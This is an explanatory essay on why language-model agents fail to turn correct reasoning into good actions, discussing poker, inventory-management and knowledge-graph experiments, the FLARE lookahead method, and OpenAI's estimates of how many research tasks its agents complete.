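The agent responds strongly to statements in its reasoning about which move is correct. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that its second-favorite move was correct, it switched every time if its original preference was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that preference was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Steering the hidden states toward another move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering in a random direction did. The agent therefore probably fails when it has to turn what it knows into a conclusion about which move is best, rather than when it has to act on that conclusion.

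### When the decision contradicts the reasons

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two steps separately in Texas Hold'em poker. Models almost always took the action they said they would. When they had to state their decision after a fixed label, Claude Haiku 4.5 took a different action 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. When a program tried to identify the decision from Haiku's ordinary prose instead, the measured mismatch rate was 26%, largely because sentences like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mention two actions. Some reports of models acting against their stated decisions may therefore be errors in reading the text.

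To study the earlier step, Wang had Haiku write down its equity and pot odds before each decision. Equity is its estimated chance of winning the pot, and pot odds are the amount it must pay to stay in, divided by the pot including that payment. Haiku then had to restate a rule to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. In one hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. Under the rule, it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

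Haiku departed from a computed reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions. Of the 653 errors that contained all the required lines, 218 (33.4%) broke Haiku's own rule like this, 37.8% came from poor estimates of equity, and the rest were close calls. All but one of these violations were more cautious than the rule, whereas trouble with comparing numbers should have produced mistakes in both directions.

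Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its violations from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The model could evidently make the comparison, and prompting could remove part of its caution. DeepSeek-Reasoner, trained to reason at length, broke the rule in only 8.4% of its interpretable errors. Most of its errors came from bad estimates rather than from failing to act on good ones.

Breaking the rule is inconsistent, but it isn't always worse poker. The rule doesn't account for opponents' behavior or later rounds of betting, and a good player might well call when the rule prescribes a raise. The experiment shows that the decision didn't follow from the stated reasons, but it is unclear how much this hurt Haiku's results.

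### Correct diagnoses, expensive orders

Costs are easier to measure in *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), where an agent manages an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Each week, the agent sees its stock, sales, freight prices, port delays and other signs of six hidden conditions, such as a failing supplier or a closed canal, then places an order and explains why. A second language model reads each explanation and records which problems the agent has recognized.

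Benchmarks often compare agents with a reference policy that can see hidden facts, which makes it impossible to tell whether an agent didn't know something or failed to act on it. The reference policy here receives only the agent's own weekly reports. It updates the probability of each hidden condition by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action that is cheapest across them. At the other extreme, a simple rule tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores all the warning signs. If *C* is the total cost, an agent's skill is

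$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{reference}}}.$$

In one scenario the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude a skill of 0.26. Four models each ran the business in the same 50 scenarios:

| Model | Hidden problems recognized | Average delay, in weeks | Average skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule |
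|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 |

The models recognized problems about equally well, and the two with the highest costs recognized them slightly sooner. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at choosing actions, not at perceiving the situation. They also report that 24% to 34% of the weeks with a correctly diagnosed problem ended with too little stock to meet demand. That figure is less useful, because shortages were rarer in the weeks when models missed the problem. This is because the worst weeks are the easiest to recognize and also the hardest to get through without a shortage.

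The researchers acknowledge that the comparison also favors the reference policy, which has the exact probabilities that govern the hidden conditions, while the models get only a verbal description. For instance, a congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested the following week, up to a limit. Without that figure, a model can diagnose the congestion correctly and still predict poorly how long it will last. Some apparent failures to act on knowledge may therefore be failures to predict.

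### How an early choice closes off the rest

One explanation for such failures is that agents choose each action by how good it looks at the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning generally works like this. A small decision tree with invented numbers shows the problem:

| First move | Immediate appeal | Payoff of the worse second move | Payoff of the better second move |
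|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that picks the move that looks best immediately goes left, and can then get at most 2, however well it chooses its second move. In a longer task, the first mistake limits what all later decisions can achieve, and each further mistake can lower that limit. Beam search helps only if it keeps the sequence that starts with "right". If five other first moves looked better than "right", a search that kept only five would drop it before reaching the 10.

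FLARE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, changes the choice in three ways. First, it simulates sequences of moves, three deep by default, and has a language model score each complete sequence against others. Second, it passes these scores back to the moves that led to them. If FLARE simulated each path in the tree once and scored it by its payoff, "left" would average 1.5 and "right" 5, so it would go right. Further simulations concentrate on branches that have done well, which would push the average for "right" toward 10. Third, like Predictive Decoding, FLARE commits only to the first move before searching again, so it can still correct an error in the simulated second move.

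The researchers prove that choosing by immediate appeal can lose any amount of reward. The proof keeps the appeal scores fixed and replaces the 10 with an arbitrarily large number. This works against any scores that don't change with that number, so it doesn't establish that a language model's own scores ignore the future. As the soft Bellman equation shows, a score for one step can include the value of everything that follows. Limited lookahead has a similar weakness. In a task of 21 moves, a planner that adds up only the next three rewards can miss five maximum-size rewards.

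The main experiments used questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. The researchers compared four ways of choosing links, using two Llama models and two versions of GPT-4o. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions, averaged over the models and two agent designs:

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
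|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate appeal | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods they compared performed equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. This is good evidence that the first choice caused much of the difference between the methods. But the researchers chose links as traps because they looked attractive and led nowhere useful, so the first column doesn't show how often ordinary questions contain one. Beam search chose more traps than immediate appeal did and still answered more questions correctly.

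The results also depend on reliable simulation. In the network of facts, the agent can see exactly where each link leads, and the researchers made sure that the network contained a path to the answer. An agent on an unfamiliar website has to guess what a click will do, and errors in those guesses accumulate as it looks further ahead, as they do in a board game.

A second test, a text-based household simulation called ALFWorld, is closer to ordinary agent work. An agent that reasoned before each action completed 61.3% of the tasks. Tree search that committed to a whole plan raised this to 73.5%, and FLARE, which replans after each action, reached 77.8%. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without explicit search. Training can apparently provide much of the same benefit as search, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that reasoning is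 inherently short-sighted.

### What current agents can finish

Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the latest models don't fit the picture of agents that commit early and rarely recover well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that its agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

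An agent can make many mistakes and still finish a long task if it corrects most of them. Suppose a task takes 100 actions and any uncorrected error ruins it. To finish 46% of such tasks, an agent that never corrected itself would have to get 99.2% of its actions right. If it corrected nine out of ten errors, it would need to get only about 92% right.

The figures for longer tasks support the same conclusion. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, an agent that finishes 46% of tasks should finish about 21% of tasks twice as long, but the estimate is 35%. This may be because agents recover from some errors, or because some kinds of work are easy for them at any length, so the average combines tasks with very different success rates.

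The rise since March may not be entirely due to better agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's data up to August, agents seldom did high-level planning, while humans set the priorities and assessed the results. An agent has less to foresee when someone has already defined the task and cut it down to four hours.

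### Can revision replace foresight?

Suppose an agent has to choose between two designs for a program, only one of which works. If it can test a design in ten minutes, it needs no foresight, because a wrong choice wastes only those ten minutes. But a blind choice fails half the time if the agent can build only one design and never change it. Revision can therefore replace foresight when the agent can detect its mistakes, gets feedback soon enough and can easily undo what it did. Software work often meets these conditions, which may help explain why coding agents succeed on long tasks even though probes of their hidden states detect only faint signs of how the code will turn out many steps later.

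Feedback alone doesn't always help much. In ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues also tested Reflexion, a method in which an agent reflects on its attempts and revises its approach. Agents using it completed 64.2% of the tasks, only three percentage points more than the same kind of agent without it and well below FLARE.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of work gives mixed evidence that agents rely on feedback more than foresight. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, where they can respond to events as they happen, but on only 35% of those that involved launching one, where settings have to be right in advance. However, their success rate was lowest, at 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models, which engineers can test and revise. Technical difficulty probably matters at least as much as the chance to correct mistakes.

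Agents also have to detect that something is wrong, because they are unlikely to revise work they have judged finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Mistakes that can't be taken back

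This dependence on feedback is a problem in the import business, because goods take at least three weeks to arrive by sea and the agent can't cancel an order. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed port congestion in week 16 and skipped its next sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it declined to order more because 104 units were already on their way, even though many of them were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. By the time it could see from the empty shelves that something was wrong, any new sea order would have arrived too late to prevent the shortage. Four weeks without stock cost between $660 and $823 each.

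DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the Suez Canal closed for two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air deliveries and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already in transit and customers bought only about 20 a week. In week 6 it correctly reported that the canal was reopening, but it could no longer recover the money. It finished with a skill of −1.45, far worse than the rule that ignores all warning signs.

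According to the model's instructions, a closure could be short or long, and later reports would show which. With nearly six weeks' supply on the way, the model could have considered both possibilities, bought a little protection and waited for the next report. To do that, it would have had to value information it didn't have yet, much as the bandit player has to value a button it hasn't pressed.
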